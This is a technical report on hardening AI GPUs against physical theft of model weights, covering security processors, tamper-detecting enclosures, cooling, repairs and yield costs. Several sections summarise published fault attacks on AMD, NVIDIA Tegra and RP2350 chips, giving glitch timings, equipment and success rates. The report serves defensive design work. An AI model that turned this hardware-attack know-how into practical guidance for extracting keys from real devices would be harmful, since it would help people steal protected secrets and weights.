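The H100's security processors start one another in a chain. According to an NVIDIA engineer's forum post that Gu and colleagues cite, the chain begins on some boards with a separate Microchip controller. The controller checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) on the GPU die. The FSP's own boot ROM also checks this firmware, which helps because an attacker could replace the controller on the circuit board. The FSP then checks and starts the GSP, and SEC2 follows.

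In confidential mode, a firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers from the host computer. Gu and colleagues tried to read all 4.2 million positions in the main register region. The firewall returned zero for 99.78% of them, but 1,042 still gave values, and NVIDIA has not published what they all mean. SEC2 can also trigger a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the host can read that memory.

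These measures protect against false firmware and a hostile host, but they don't detect a laser, a voltage glitch or a cut wire. Gu and colleagues found the security processors largely undocumented, so the H100 may have sensors for such attacks that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed.

Two open designs are easier to assess. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed Caliptra, a root of trust (the component on which all later security checks depend) that companies can build into data-centre chips. Its firmware can use the keys in its vault but can't read them, and its fused secret stays encrypted until a hardware engine needs it. OpenTitan is closer to a smartcard, with two processor cores in lock-step and a masked AES engine as well as its alert handler and scrambled memory. Both projects publish digital logic, so a GPU maker would have to add analogue voltage and light sensors suited to its own manufacturing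 process.

### A separate secure element on the module

A GPU maker could instead mount a finished secure element beside the GPU. The element could use an older process, carry a full set of smartcard defences and have its own certificate. The maker could also replace it with a better one without redesigning the GPU.

The wires between the two chips are the main weakness. Researchers have read disk-encryption keys from the circuit-board wires between laptop processors and separate security chips, which sent the keys unencrypted. Encrypting the link prevents this, but the GPU then needs its own key to use it, and that key must be protected on the GPU die. Without such a pairing key, an attacker could also move the element to a counterfeit GPU. The element can sign a report about the GPU's firmware, but it depends on the GPU for the report's contents.

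Secure elements also differ in what they can withstand. The ATECC508A, a Microchip secure memory used in a Bitcoin wallet, has voltage glitch sensors and a shield in its top metal layer. It has no laser countermeasures, according to Hériveaux in *Black-box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory*. A later talk, *Defeating A Secure Element With Multiple Laser Fault Injections*, covers its successor, the ATECC608A, whose circuit looked the same under an infrared microscope. The speaker suggested that Microchip might have changed only the firmware in ROM, a change that can't fix hardware weaknesses.

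A GPU maker could also put the root of trust inside the package, where its wires are harder to reach. In *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026) review designs for packages that combine dies from several vendors. They warn that a central security die has a limited view of traffic between the other dies, and they favour building the security logic into the interposer so that all messages between dies pass through it. Checking the messages lowers performance by about 4% on average in the designs they review. This approach mainly addresses malicious dies, which are a smaller concern when NVIDIA designs both GPU dies. But an interposer made in an older process could also have room for tamper sensors.

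### Attacks on AMD and NVIDIA security processors

AMD's Secure Processor, a small processor on the die of a server CPU, is a close parallel to a GPU's security block. It manages the keys that encrypt customers' virtual machines. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) took control of it in three generations of AMD's Epyc CPUs.

At start-up, the Secure Processor loads a public key from a flash chip on the motherboard and compares the key's hash with a value in its boot ROM. It then uses this key to check later firmware. The team put their own key in the flash chip and lowered the supply voltage during the comparison. The processor accepted their key in about one of every 500 to 800 attempts.

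The team attacked an Epyc CPU without opening its package. The CPU controls its external voltage regulators through a simple bus on the motherboard, and the team soldered two wires to this bus to send false commands. They timed the attack by watching traffic to the flash chip. A large power network helps stabilise a GPU's voltage, but this is less reassuring if an attacker can make the regulator itself lower the voltage. Buhren and Krachenfels doubt that authenticating the commands would help, because an attacker could replace the regulator.

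With their own firmware running, the team used AMD's debugging function to decrypt a virtual machine's memory, even though the customer's settings prohibited it. They also extracted the keys that prove a CPU is genuine. Someone with these keys can use forged attestation reports against other machines without having physical access to them.

AMD had tried to limit the damage from a leaked key by tying newer keys to the firmware version. For version v, the processor hashes a secret 255 − v times, so someone who has the result for an old version can't work backwards to the result for a newer one. The team labelled their false firmware as version 255, which gave them the unhashed secrets, and from these they derived valid keys for every version. The H100 also mixes a fused secret with firmware measurements to derive its attestation key, so a glitch before that step could have similar consequences.

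In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) attacked NVIDIA's Tegra X2, which combines CPU cores and a GPU for use in cars and other embedded systems. Its boot ROM contains a hidden factory-testing loader that runs unsigned code. A fuse setting disables this loader in chips on sale. The team removed capacitors from the boot processor's supply and used a transistor to short the supply to ground for about 11 microseconds during the fuse check. This started the loader, which they used to extract the rest of the boot ROM and the keys for the next stage of firmware.

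NVIDIA suggested protecting existing boards with tough resin, metal covers and capacitors buried in the circuit board. Bittner and colleagues replied that an attacker could move the chip to a custom board. They also found double checks and other software defences in leaked boot code for a revised Tegra X1, but the X2 did not use them.

### A chip with glitch detectors

The RP2350, a microcontroller that Raspberry Pi launched in 2024, has four glitch detectors and a coprocessor that helps protect its boot code. Raspberry Pi offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* and Muench, Cullen and colleagues' *Security through Transparency* (2025) both describe four winning attacks and a fifth by Hextree, a firm Raspberry Pi had paid to test the chip.

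Kévin Courdesses avoided the glitch detectors by using a laser. He ground away part of the package to expose the back of the die and fired a pulse just before the chip hashed its firmware. The fault made the chip hash a different, properly signed program, so the signature check passed and the chip ran his unsigned code.

Hextree used a small coil above the chip to create electromagnetic faults too localised to trigger the detectors. Two precisely timed faults left protected memory unlocked. Hextree also tested the detectors against ordinary voltage glitches, and even at the highest sensitivity the detectors missed enough of them to make an attack feasible with some effort.

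Another entry is directly relevant to fused keys. The security company IOActive used a focused ion beam to image the RP2350's antifuses, which store bits as permanent connections. The image showed whether at least one cell in each pair contained a 1, but not which cell. Storing every bit as 01 or 10 defeats this version of the attack because all pairs then look the same, though IOActive might be able to separate the cells by editing the circuit.

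| Target | Equipment | Success | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Secure Processor (Buhren and Krachenfels) | $30 microcontroller and $12 flash programmer | 0.13 to 0.20% per attempt; average wait of 13.5 to 46.5 minutes | Acknowledged the findings but made no official statement |
| NVIDIA Tegra X2 (Bittner and colleagues) | FPGA board and a transistor | First success after about 8 hours; then reliably in under 10 seconds | Reproduced the attack and said newer Tegra chips have countermeasures |
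| RP2350, laser (Raspberry Pi) | Custom-built laser system on a limited budget | Succeeded; no rate given | Planned a hardware fix |
| RP2350, electromagnetic (Raspberry Pi) | Pulse generator and coil | "Reasonable reliability" | Recommended disabling the USB bootloader |

Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well its detectors work and how much a laser attack costs. Later revisions of the RP2350 fixed four of the five weaknesses, but not antifuse imaging. The chip's failures show that a few voltage sensors can't replace light sensors and detectors spread across the whole block. They don't show that a well-funded security block would fail too, because the RP2350 is an inexpensive microcontroller. Intel's calibrated detector, for example, withstood an outside laboratory's voltage, clock and electromagnetic attacks.

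All three chips were vulnerable during start-up, when a GPU's compute units would still be idle. A GPU maker could therefore set strict glitch-detection thresholds while the chip checks its firmware, then relax them before heavy work begins.

### How laboratories score attacks

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, has five levels of vulnerability testing. Smartcard chips normally have to meet the highest, AVA_VAN.5, which requires resistance to attackers with "high attack potential". Laboratories score physical attacks on these chips using tables from the Joint Interpretation Library (JIL), a collection of supporting documents for Common Criteria evaluations in Europe.

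The tables give points for the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise and knowledge of the design, the number of chips needed, the equipment, and access to special test samples. Evaluators score discovering an attack and repeating it separately, then add the two scores. A chip can get the highest rating only if no practical attack on it scores below 31 points. The attack on AMD's Secure Processor would almost certainly score well below that, because it uses cheap equipment and public information and takes less than a day to repeat.

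A laboratory could evaluate a security block inside a GPU in the same way, using Eurosmart's protection profile as a basis. In 2019, Qualcomm obtained a smartcard-level certificate for the secure processor in its Snapdragon 855 phone chip. Destroying 30 GPUs during testing would cost about €900,000 at the estimated price, which a GPU maker could afford.

The scope of the certificate would be harder to settle. Testing the block on a separate small chip would be simpler, but its power supply, cooling and neighbouring circuits would differ from those on the GPU. A certificate for the block would also not cover keys in copy engines elsewhere on the die unless the evaluation included them. Each new GPU generation would need at least a partial re-evaluation, and the schedule leaves little time for it.

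Even the highest rating falls short of SL5. A certified chip may still be vulnerable to known attacks, provided they take enough effort to score 31 points or more. The scale doesn't distinguish between a skilled criminal laboratory that just reaches this score and the far larger operation that SL5 assumes. A certificate can show that a block has no known vulnerability to low-effort attacks, but an SL5 operator would need further testing against state-level attacks.

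### Following a key across two dies

The H100 has one die, whereas Blackwell has two, and NVIDIA's public descriptions don't show how keys travel between them. Suppose that the security block is on die A and that each die has half of the encryption engines and connects to four of the eight HBM stacks. A key would then take this route:

1. The security block derives the session keys. If the GPU has the same 32 copy-engine keys as the H100, 16 travel through wiring on die A and 16 cross the die-to-die link to die B.
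2. If the GPU also encrypts its HBM, each die needs memory encryption engines. Mike Borza of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that designers usually place such engines close to the memory controllers. Of the 640 engines needed for 8 TB per second, 320 would be on die B and receive their keys over the link.
3. If the GPU encrypts NVLink, the connection to other GPUs, it needs keys for each partner. In an eight-GPU server, every GPU would have at least seven. Gu and colleagues report that Hopper GPUs such as the H100 leave this traffic unencrypted for performance reasons, and that NVIDIA was expected to add encryption with Blackwell.

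The protected area therefore has to include the wires to the engines, the registers where the engines store their keys, and the die-to-die link. Otherwise, even if the block itself is perfectly hardened, an attacker could read the keys a few millimetres away.

A designer has to choose how many wires carry each key. At 2 GHz, a single wire can transfer a 256-bit key in 128 nanoseconds and is easy to shield, but an attacker needs only one needle to read every bit. With 256 parallel wires, the attacker needs many more contacts, but the shield has to cover a wider area. As a compromise, the designer can split the key into two random shares and send them along separate routes. It also helps that session keys change, because laser voltage probing requires many repetitions of the same signal, and a key that crosses a wire only once would be hard to read that way.

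Encrypting the whole die-to-die link, which carries 10 TB per second, would require 800 engines of the 100 Gb/s class, and the extra delay would slow the compute units. Encrypting only the key messages would take very little hardware. Each die could have its own small security block and a shared secret that the manufacturer installs when it joins the dies. The two blocks would authenticate each other at start-up, and die A would send no keys until it had verified die B. Two complete secure elements of 4 square mm each would take up 0.5% of the silicon. Die B's block would still have to send decrypted keys over the wires to each engine.

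### Raising an alarm on either die

If the alarm system had a single controller on die A, die B's keys would be erased only if the alarm signal crossed the link. An attacker who blocked that signal could tamper with die B while its keys stayed in place. It would be safer for each die to have its own alarm controller, which would erase that die's keys as soon as a local sensor triggered and then alert the other die. The GPU can't continue its job with half its keys missing, so erasing the other half adds little to the harm done by a false alarm.

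Each die also has to treat losing the other's signal as an alarm. The dies could exchange a regular signal that depends on their shared secret, so that an attacker couldn't imitate it. If they sent it every 50 nanoseconds and responded after two missed signals, then with OpenTitan's fastest response of 167 nanoseconds, erasure would finish about 270 nanoseconds after the signal stopped. That is shorter than the 430-nanosecond voltage drop that froze the PolarFire chip. The signal would need its own wires, because pauses on the main data link could cause false alarms.

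This arrangement works only if at least one die keeps running. If an attacker freezes die A, die B can erase its own keys but not those on die A. If both dies share a power supply, one voltage drop could freeze them together. Each die therefore also needs an erasure circuit that works without a clock.

Separate supplies would let each die monitor the other's voltage. Buhren and Krachenfels, as well as Bittner and colleagues, point to an NVIDIA patent for a similar circuit, in which sensors on one supply detect glitches on another. Both teams consider it promising but warn that some glitch shapes might cause faults without triggering it.

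### How much this protects the weights

A hardened block protects weights from attackers who use the GPU's own firmware to steal them. An attacker who took control of the security processors might be able to make a copy engine send the contents of the HBM to another computer, much as Buhren and Krachenfels used AMD's debugging function. At 64 GB per second, copying 288 GB would take 4.5 seconds. Blocking this route would force the attacker to use probes or side channels, which are far slower and more difficult.

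The protection also depends on the CPU, because the driver in the customer's virtual machine has the same session keys as the GPU. An attacker who breaks the CPU's security processor can read those keys from the virtual machine's memory without touching the GPU. Gu and colleagues note that any compromise of the virtual machine undermines the GPU's confidential mode. Hardening only the GPU's security block would leave the virtual machine's copy of the keys with weaker protection.

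Hardening the block that holds the keys does not protect plaintext weights in the caches, registers and matrix units. An attacker who probes only the compute logic would trigger none of the block's sensors, and the GPU would continue to sign valid attestation reports.

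## Tamper-detecting enclosures around the package or module

An enclosure around the whole GPU module would protect the plaintext weights in HBM and on the dies, which a hardened security block leaves exposed. Whether one is practical depends mainly on cooling and repairs.

### How an HSM housing works

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier et al., 2019) describes the housing of the IBM 4765, a cryptographic coprocessor on a plug-in card that IBM has since replaced with newer models. A flexible plastic sheet wraps around the circuit board. Conductive tracks zigzag across the sheet in four layers, and those on the most sensitive layer are at most 300 micrometres apart. The track layout varies at random from card to card. A hard, opaque resin covers the sheet, so an attacker has to get through the resin without damaging the tracks underneath.

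A circuit inside the housing continuously measures the resistance of the tracks. If someone cuts one, the resistance changes and the circuit erases the keys from battery-backed memory. A light sensor inside provides a second check. HSMs commonly monitor temperature and voltage too, because an attacker may chill the memory or lower the supply voltage.

The battery causes many of the practical problems. If it runs down, the keys are lost. It has to power the alarm circuit from the factory onwards, including during shipping, when heat, cold and vibration can set off false alarms. Manufacturers therefore ship these cards in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specified the 4765 only for ambient temperatures between 10 and 35 °C, but liquid-cooled GPU racks often use water above 35 °C.

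### Levels 3 and 4 of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has four security levels. For a module with several chips, the two highest set these physical requirements:

- **Level 3:** The module needs a hard coating or a strong enclosure that an attacker can't remove without probably causing serious damage. If it has doors or removable covers, opening one must erase any unprotected keys. Ventilation holes must not allow undetected probing. The module must also either respond to abnormal voltage and temperature or pass tests under those conditions.
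- **Level 4:** A tamper-detecting envelope must surround the module and respond to drilling, cutting, grinding, melting or dissolving by erasing the keys. The module must respond to abnormal voltage and temperature, and it needs protection against fault injection.

A Level 4 certificate doesn't guarantee a fine mesh. HP's Atalla module had covers with tracks 1 mm wide and 1 mm apart that formed a single loop, and one version reached Level 4 under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. The only apparent difference Immler and colleagues found between the Level 3 and Level 4 versions was that the Level 4 version also erased its keys outside a set temperature range. An SL5 operator would therefore need to know how the enclosure works as well as its rating.

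### Covers that generate their own key

Immler and colleagues removed the battery by deriving the key from the cover itself. The 2018 version was an envelope that needed a custom manufacturing process. The 2019 version uses ordinary flexible circuit board, measures 140 by 140 mm and is 243 micrometres thick.

Inside the cover, between two grounded shields, 16 electrodes in one layer cross 16 in another to form 256 sensing areas, each with about 1,800 tiny overlaps between tracks. Small manufacturing differences in the tracks give every cover its own pattern of capacitances, so the cover works as a PUF. At start-up, a circuit under the cover spends 384 milliseconds measuring the differences between neighbouring areas, then corrects errors and derives a key from the 128 results. The same electrodes then monitor the cover while the device runs. The team estimated from measurements on 115 covers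 that each contains about 665 bits of randomness under ideal conditions.

The tracks and gaps are 100 micrometres wide, so a hole 300 micrometres across always cuts at least one electrode in each layer. The team drilled several covers and tried to repair some of the damage with thin copper wire:

| Attack | Values changed, out of 128 | Randomness lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole, no repair | At least 23 | About 80 bits |
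| 5 mm hole, electrodes reconnected | 18 | 62 bits |
| 0.3 mm hole, electrodes reconnected | 8 | About 28 bits |

An attacker who obtained all the other measurements would still have to guess the lost bits. A computer can easily guess 28 bits, and the team acknowledges that the key would then no longer be safe. However, a separate check of the total capacitance would have detected all three attacks when the device was switched on. The team also made the 5 mm attack easier than a real one by reconnecting the inner electrodes before mounting the cover.

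These results are encouraging for a cover designed to match Level 3, but they don't extend to SL5. The team assumed holes of at least 300 micrometres and treated removing the cover as impractical. An SL5 attacker could use finer tools and practise on many covers. Some manufacturers can make tracks 25 micrometres wide. If the gaps shrank too, this would lower the hole-size limit to about 75 micrometres, but more covers would have defects. CCC's *Physical unclonable functions* (2019), a conference talk on such enclosures, also lists sensitivity to ageing and the environment among their drawbacks.

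A key-generating cover would be especially useful for a GPU in a shipping crate because it needs no power. If someone opens the cover to hide a probe in the package, the GPU can't derive the right key when the operator switches it on. This works only if the GPU needs the cover's key to prove its identity. If the identity key is still readable in fuses, an attacker can discard the cover and read the fuses directly.

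### The FlexHEG enclosure

In their *Interim Report* (2024) on the FlexHEG proposal, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues identify three ways a GPU differs from the chips that HSM housings protect. It gives off much more heat, its data connections may be more extensive or delicate, and its high temperatures could upset the calibration of the tamper sensors.

The main sensor could be a mesh whose resistance or capacitance the system measures. Alternatively, the system could send radio waves through the enclosure and look for changes in the response, although the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite had been tested only with metal probes. They would also add sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage glitches, temperature and the rate at which temperature changes. Several sensors should be able to trigger the tamper response independently, so that an attacker can't disable them all from a single point.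 In his talk *flexHEG*, Davidad, a co-author of the interim report, also proposes ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise generators at the boundary to hide any signals that leak out.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that operators might accept a cost increase of 1 to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with high-level political support. For a €30,000 GPU, these increases would be €300 to €600, €1,500 and €6,000, respectively. They are not estimates of what an enclosure would cost. According to the interim report, there is no major reason to expect a high cost per unit, but the cost would depend on the design.

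They estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, with deployment possible in one to three years. A tamper-evident enclosure only shows afterwards that someone opened it. That may be enough to verify compliance with a treaty, but discovering a theft does not recover the weights. Petrie and Aarne gave tamper-responsive enclosures a lower priority in their plan, partly because they expected companies to develop them commercially to protect weights.

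Early prototypes have focused on other parts of the proposal. In 2024 the FlexHEG team was building a demonstration from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit and did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip's power draw. Neither prototype shows that a sealed enclosure would work around a chip that draws more than a kilowatt.

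The proposal's supporters are cautious about claiming that enclosures can stop state attackers. The interim report said it was unclear whether such attackers could defeat the best enclosures. By 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought state attackers probably could, at a cost per device that was hard to estimate. The two knew of no public break of the Level 4 devices then on sale from IBM and Private Machines, but researchers had broken an older IBM coprocessor. Davidad considers protection against physical attack "less clearly possible" than software without exploitable bugs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists robust tamper protection among the open challenges.

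### Getting the heat out

An HSM card that draws an estimated 25 W gives off about one fifty-sixth as much heat as Blackwell Ultra at 1,400 W. The heat also leaves a GPU through a much smaller area, so the same plastic layer causes a far larger temperature rise. The cover from Immler and colleagues contains 129 micrometres of plastic and adhesive, with copper making up the rest. At an assumed conductivity of 0.2 W per metre per degree and the dies' heat flow of 0.6 W per square mm, the rise (heat flow times thickness, divided by conductivity) is

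600,000 × 0.000129 / 0.2 = 387 degrees

Ceramic filler might make the plastic conduct heat ten times as well, but the temperature would still rise by about 39 degrees. Without filler, the plastic could be at most 1.7 micrometres thick if the rise is to stay below 5 degrees. The table compares this layout with others. All values are estimates and leave out hot spots and imperfect contact between layers.

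| Heat path | Heat flow | Added temperature |
|---|---|---|
| HSM card, 25 W spread over a 140 × 140 mm cover | 0.0013 W/mm² | 0.8 degrees |
| GPU, cover between dies and cold plate | 0.6 W/mm² | 387 degrees |
| GPU, 1,400 W spread evenly over a 140 × 140 mm cover | 0.07 W/mm² | 46 degrees |
| GPU, solid copper wall 20 mm thick on the dies | 0.6 W/mm² | 30 degrees |
| GPU, mesh around the outside of the cold plate | None through the mesh | None from the mesh |

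The copper row adapts a calculation by Petrie and colleagues, who found a 42-degree temperature rise for an older, 700 W chip. A thinner copper wall would conduct heat well enough, but copper alone doesn't detect drilling, and adding a plastic mesh on top would bring back much of the heat problem.

The cold plate therefore has to go inside the mesh. If it formed part of the wall, the mesh would have a gap directly above the bare silicon, where a back-side attacker wants to get in. With the plate inside, the coolant carries the heat out, so the mesh can be as thick as the designer likes.

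### Openings for coolant, power and data

Removing 1,400 W with water that warms by 10 degrees takes about 2 litres per minute. At a flow speed of 1.5 metres per second, the inlet and outlet pipes each need an inner diameter of just over 5 mm. Immler and colleagues considered a single hole 3 to 6 mm across enough to expose a chip, so each pipe is as wide as the holes a mesh is supposed to prevent. However, a tool in the pipe reaches only the channels inside the cold plate, so the attacker would still have to cut through the metal to reach the dies. Draining the coolant would also make a working GPU overheat.

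Petrie and Aarne suggest covering the coolant opening with a barrier that lets liquid through but blocks tools. For air-cooled GPUs, they propose metal-coated foam. The foam leaves no straight path into the enclosure, and a radio sensor could check the foam's shape. Another option is a closed coolant loop inside the enclosure, with a heat exchanger in the wall. An exchanger with 0.05 square metres of surface, transferring 3,000 W per square metre per degree, would add about 9 degrees. The loop would also need a pump inside the enclosure, where technicians couldn't reach it.

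Power wiring needs less space in the enclosure wall if the voltage regulators are inside. A 48-volt supply would carry about 29 A through the wall, compared with an estimated 1,250 A at the dies' own voltage. Enclosing the regulators would also have blocked the attack on AMD's Secure Processor, which relied on wires soldered to the regulator's control bus. It would keep an attacker from removing the capacitors that slow a sudden voltage drop. The attacker could still disturb the 48-volt supply from outside, so the GPU would need its own glitch detectors.

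Data links can pass through the wall as long as the traffic is encrypted. Petrie and Aarne estimate very roughly that encrypting an H100's traffic to other GPUs would take the equivalent of 3% of its computing power, compared with 11% for all its HBM traffic. Encrypting the HBM is less necessary if it is inside the enclosure, although encryption would still allow faster erasure.

The joint between the cover and the circuit board is another weak point. In a patent filed in 2019, *Enclosure-to-board interface with tamper-detect circuit(s)*, Fadden, Busby and colleagues glue the enclosure to tracks on the board that have deliberate weak spots, so prying it off should break a track and raise an alarm. A GPU board would also need protection inside its edges, because an attacker could otherwise drill in sideways between the covers.

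### Attacks that on-die sensors might miss

An enclosure detects the attacker's approach to the chip, so it can catch attacks that leave the circuit almost undisturbed.

| Attack | Why an on-die sensor might miss it | What the enclosure does |
|---|---|---|
| Laser voltage probing | Longer wavelengths free almost no electrons | Detects the attacker removing the cold plate |
| Thermal laser stimulation of an unpowered chip | The sensor has no power | A battery-backed mesh erases the key; a key-generating cover no longer produces it |
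| Localised electromagnetic pulse | The pulse may fall between sensors | Keeps the coil away from the package |
| Tapping the HBM wiring | The wires run through the interposer, outside the dies | Surrounds the interposer and memory |
| Imaging the fuses | The chip is switched off | Protects the key only if the fuses store it in encrypted form |

The strongest argument for an enclosure is that it protects the HBM wiring, which no sensor on the GPU dies can cover. An enclosure also makes optical probing much harder, because the attacker needs a clear view of the silicon and a lens close to it, which requires a far larger opening than a needle does.

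The cold plate also helps against drilling. According to Immler and colleagues, a fine drill can reach a depth of about 15 times its diameter. If the top of the cold plate is 15 mm above the dies, an attacker needs a hole at least 1 mm wide, which would cut several tracks in each layer of their mesh. Attacks that don't require drilling remain possible. The team's X-ray images clearly showed the mesh through its copper shield, but not the capacitances that determine the key. An enclosure also protects any malicious component that someone installed before the factory sealed the enclosure.

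### Repairs and returns

HSM makers can design a housing that nobody ever opens. Immler and colleagues designed one that even the legitimate owner can't open to service the parts inside. This is harder to accept for a €30,000 GPU, because coolant can leak, cold plates can clog, and the thermal material between plate and die can deteriorate. If the mesh enclosed all of these parts, its sensors couldn't distinguish a technician replacing a cold plate from an attacker.

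If 5% of GPU modules a year developed a fault that required opening the enclosure, an operator with 100,000 GPUs would open about 5,000 a year. That is over 400 times the 12 false erasures a year allowed by a target of one a month. An attacker could try to pass off tampering as one of these repairs. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend developing maintenance procedures together with the enclosure and having an outside team test both.

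The interim report favours one accelerator per enclosure, because staff can then replace a faulty unit much as they do now. Couplings for coolant, power and data should be outside the mesh, so that technicians can fix a leaking hose without triggering an erasure. A larger enclosure would need less redesign of each GPU module but would be much harder to maintain. At the same 5% fault rate, an enclosure with 72 GPUs, the number in NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, would have a 2.5% chance of going a year without a fault.

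An operator could install spare GPUs and leave the enclosure closed. To have 72 working GPUs after five years, the operator would need about 93 at the start, and the 21 spares would cost around €630,000. The network would also have to keep working when GPUs fail. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be simpler in an NVL72, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in the grid that links Google's TPU chips.

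The operator has to erase a GPU's secrets before sending it back to the vendor for repair. The vendor then opens the enclosure, repairs the GPU, fits a new cover, registers its key and issues a new certificate. A flexible circuit-board cover should cost little compared with the GPU, so most of the expense would be labour and downtime. The repair shop would need the same security as the factory, because anyone who installs a probe there could seal it inside with a genuine new cover.

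## Yield, area and performance cost for a two-die GPU

An enclosure leaves the GPU dies unchanged, but meshes, sensors and protected logic on the dies take up area and add circuits that can be faulty. They therefore reduce both the speed of each GPU and the number of working GPUs per wafer. The lost speed usually costs more than the lost GPUs.

### How defects determine yield

Yield is the share of dies that work. The simplest model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that any defect ruins the die it hits. If a die has area A and the process leaves D defects per unit of area, the Poisson formula gives the probability that a die has no defects:

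Y = exp(−A D)

For a GPU die of 8 square cm and an assumed 0.1 defects per square cm, the yield is exp(−0.8), or 44.9%. Making the die 1% larger lowers it to exp(−0.808), or 44.6%, a loss of just under 0.4 percentage points.

Real defects tend to cluster. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips made of several dies, therefore uses the negative binomial formula:

Y = (1 + A D / c)<sup>−c</sup>

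A smaller c means stronger clustering. With an assumed c of 3, the same die has a yield of 49.2%, because several defects often fall on one die and leave its neighbours intact. An extra 1% of area then lowers the yield by 0.3 percentage points. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) uses the same formula but draws D and c from a range for each process.

The assumed 0.1 defects per square cm is close to a published value for TSMC's N5 process. *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* (Cutress, 2020) reported that N5 had 0.10 to 0.11 defects per square cm in August 2020, and TSMC expected the rate to fall further. Blackwell's 4NP process belongs to the same family. TSMC's public comparisons for newer processes are relative. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* covers a 2025 chart that has no absolute values, and Semiconductor Engineering (2026) reports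 only that defects are falling faster on the 2 nm process than they did on the 3 nm one.

The defect density of Rubin's 3 nm process is therefore less certain. *CATCH* (2025), another cost model, assumes 0.5 defects per square cm at 3 nm, which would leave fewer than 2% of reticle-sized dies free of defects. Its cheapest 3 nm layout uses nine dies of 88 square mm. NVIDIA could hardly sell two-die GPUs in volume at that defect density, so 0.5 is probably pessimistic.

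Manufacturers test dies before packaging them because only 20% of untested Blackwell-sized pairs would have two perfect dies. Epoch AI estimates that 65 to 95% of B200 packages then work, and that the dies and memory in a failed package are lost. According to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, the two dies cost about $900, the packaging $1,100 and the memory $2,900. A faulty tamper circuit therefore costs about $450 if the manufacturer finds it on the wafer and $4,900 after packaging.

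### Why GPU makers switch off faulty blocks

Both formulas treat every defect as fatal to the die. GPU makers avoid much of this loss by building more compute blocks than they sell and disabling the faulty ones. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), an account by a competing chip-maker, gives 144 compute blocks for NVIDIA's H100, of which 132 are active. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* gives the same numbers from NVIDIA's specification. A defect in a compute block therefore wastes about 6 square mm of silicon instead of the whole 814 square mm die. NVIDIA's full Blackwell Ultra design has 160 compute blocks, while Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, give 148 for the B200.

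Suppose compute blocks fill half of each die and a defect anywhere else is fatal. Yield then rises from 45% to exp(−0.4), or 67%, which is near the top of the 40 to 70% range that Epoch AI assumes for the B200. Twelve spare blocks per GPU, or six per die, are far more than random defects require, because fewer than one die in a million would have more than six faulty blocks. NVIDIA may also use the spares to leave out blocks that are slow or waste power.

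Adding a tamper circuit to a die that can't grow can make more defects fatal, even though the expected number of defects stays the same. If 8 square mm of circuitry without spares replaces compute blocks, 0.8% of otherwise good dies fail. That lowers a 67% yield by about 0.5 points, slightly more than enlarging the die by 1% would.

A die-wide mesh adds its own defects. If the mesh layer had 5% of the process's defect density, or 0.005 defects per square cm, a break or short in the mesh would spoil about 4% of otherwise good dies. The mesh wires run from one edge of the die to the other, so disabling the compute block under a broken wire doesn't stop the alarm.

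The network that carries alarms has a similar weakness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* that one failed router can cut a healthy processor core off from the rest of a chip. A broken alarm wire could likewise cut off a row of working sensors, or leave the GPU permanently in alarm.

### Tamper circuits that can survive a defect

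A designer could divide the mesh into segments, one over each compute block, and give each segment its own pattern generator and comparator. The manufacturer could then disable a faulty segment along with the block beneath it and use a spare block. But disabling a segment leaves about 5 square mm unshielded, where an attacker can drill, so the designer has to keep shared buses and key wires out of that area. The areas between blocks also need mesh segments, and the manufacturer can't disable the circuits there.

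If a shield is divided into smaller segments, a defect that disables one leaves a smaller hole. Cerebras uses the same approach for computing. Its cores are 0.05 square mm each, so a defect wastes about 1% as much silicon as it would in a GPU's compute block. In a shield, however, each segment adds a comparator and a boundary that an attacker can target.

Spare wires waste less silicon. If each group of 100 mesh wires had two spares, the manufacturer could replace a broken wire, or two that had shorted together, and recover nearly all of the 4% loss with 2% more wire. Liu and colleagues note that two standards for connecting dies, AIB and UCIe, already include spare contacts or lanes at very little cost.

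The replaced wire is still there, but nothing monitors it, so an attacker can cut it without being detected. In a mesh with a pitch of 0.5 micrometres, one such wire leaves a gap as wide as those in a 1-micrometre mesh. By the earlier estimate, this lowers the aspect ratio the mesh can withstand from about 11 to about 5. The gap is in a different place on each GPU, so the attacker first has to find it or read the list of repairs.

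The manufacturer could blow a fuse to disconnect any glitch monitor or light sensor that raises a constant alarm. Losing one of 6,400 glitch monitors leaves about 0.25 square mm with weaker coverage. The factory also has to trigger each sensor to find any that never raise an alarm.

An attacker could use any of the three kinds of repair to disable sensors. The glitch attack on NVIDIA's Tegra X2 disturbed a fuse check, and a similar attack could make a GPU treat a working sensor as faulty. The designer can limit this risk by setting a maximum number of repairs in hardware and forbidding repairs to neighbouring sensors. The attestation report could also include the repair list, so customers can reject a GPU whose list has changed.

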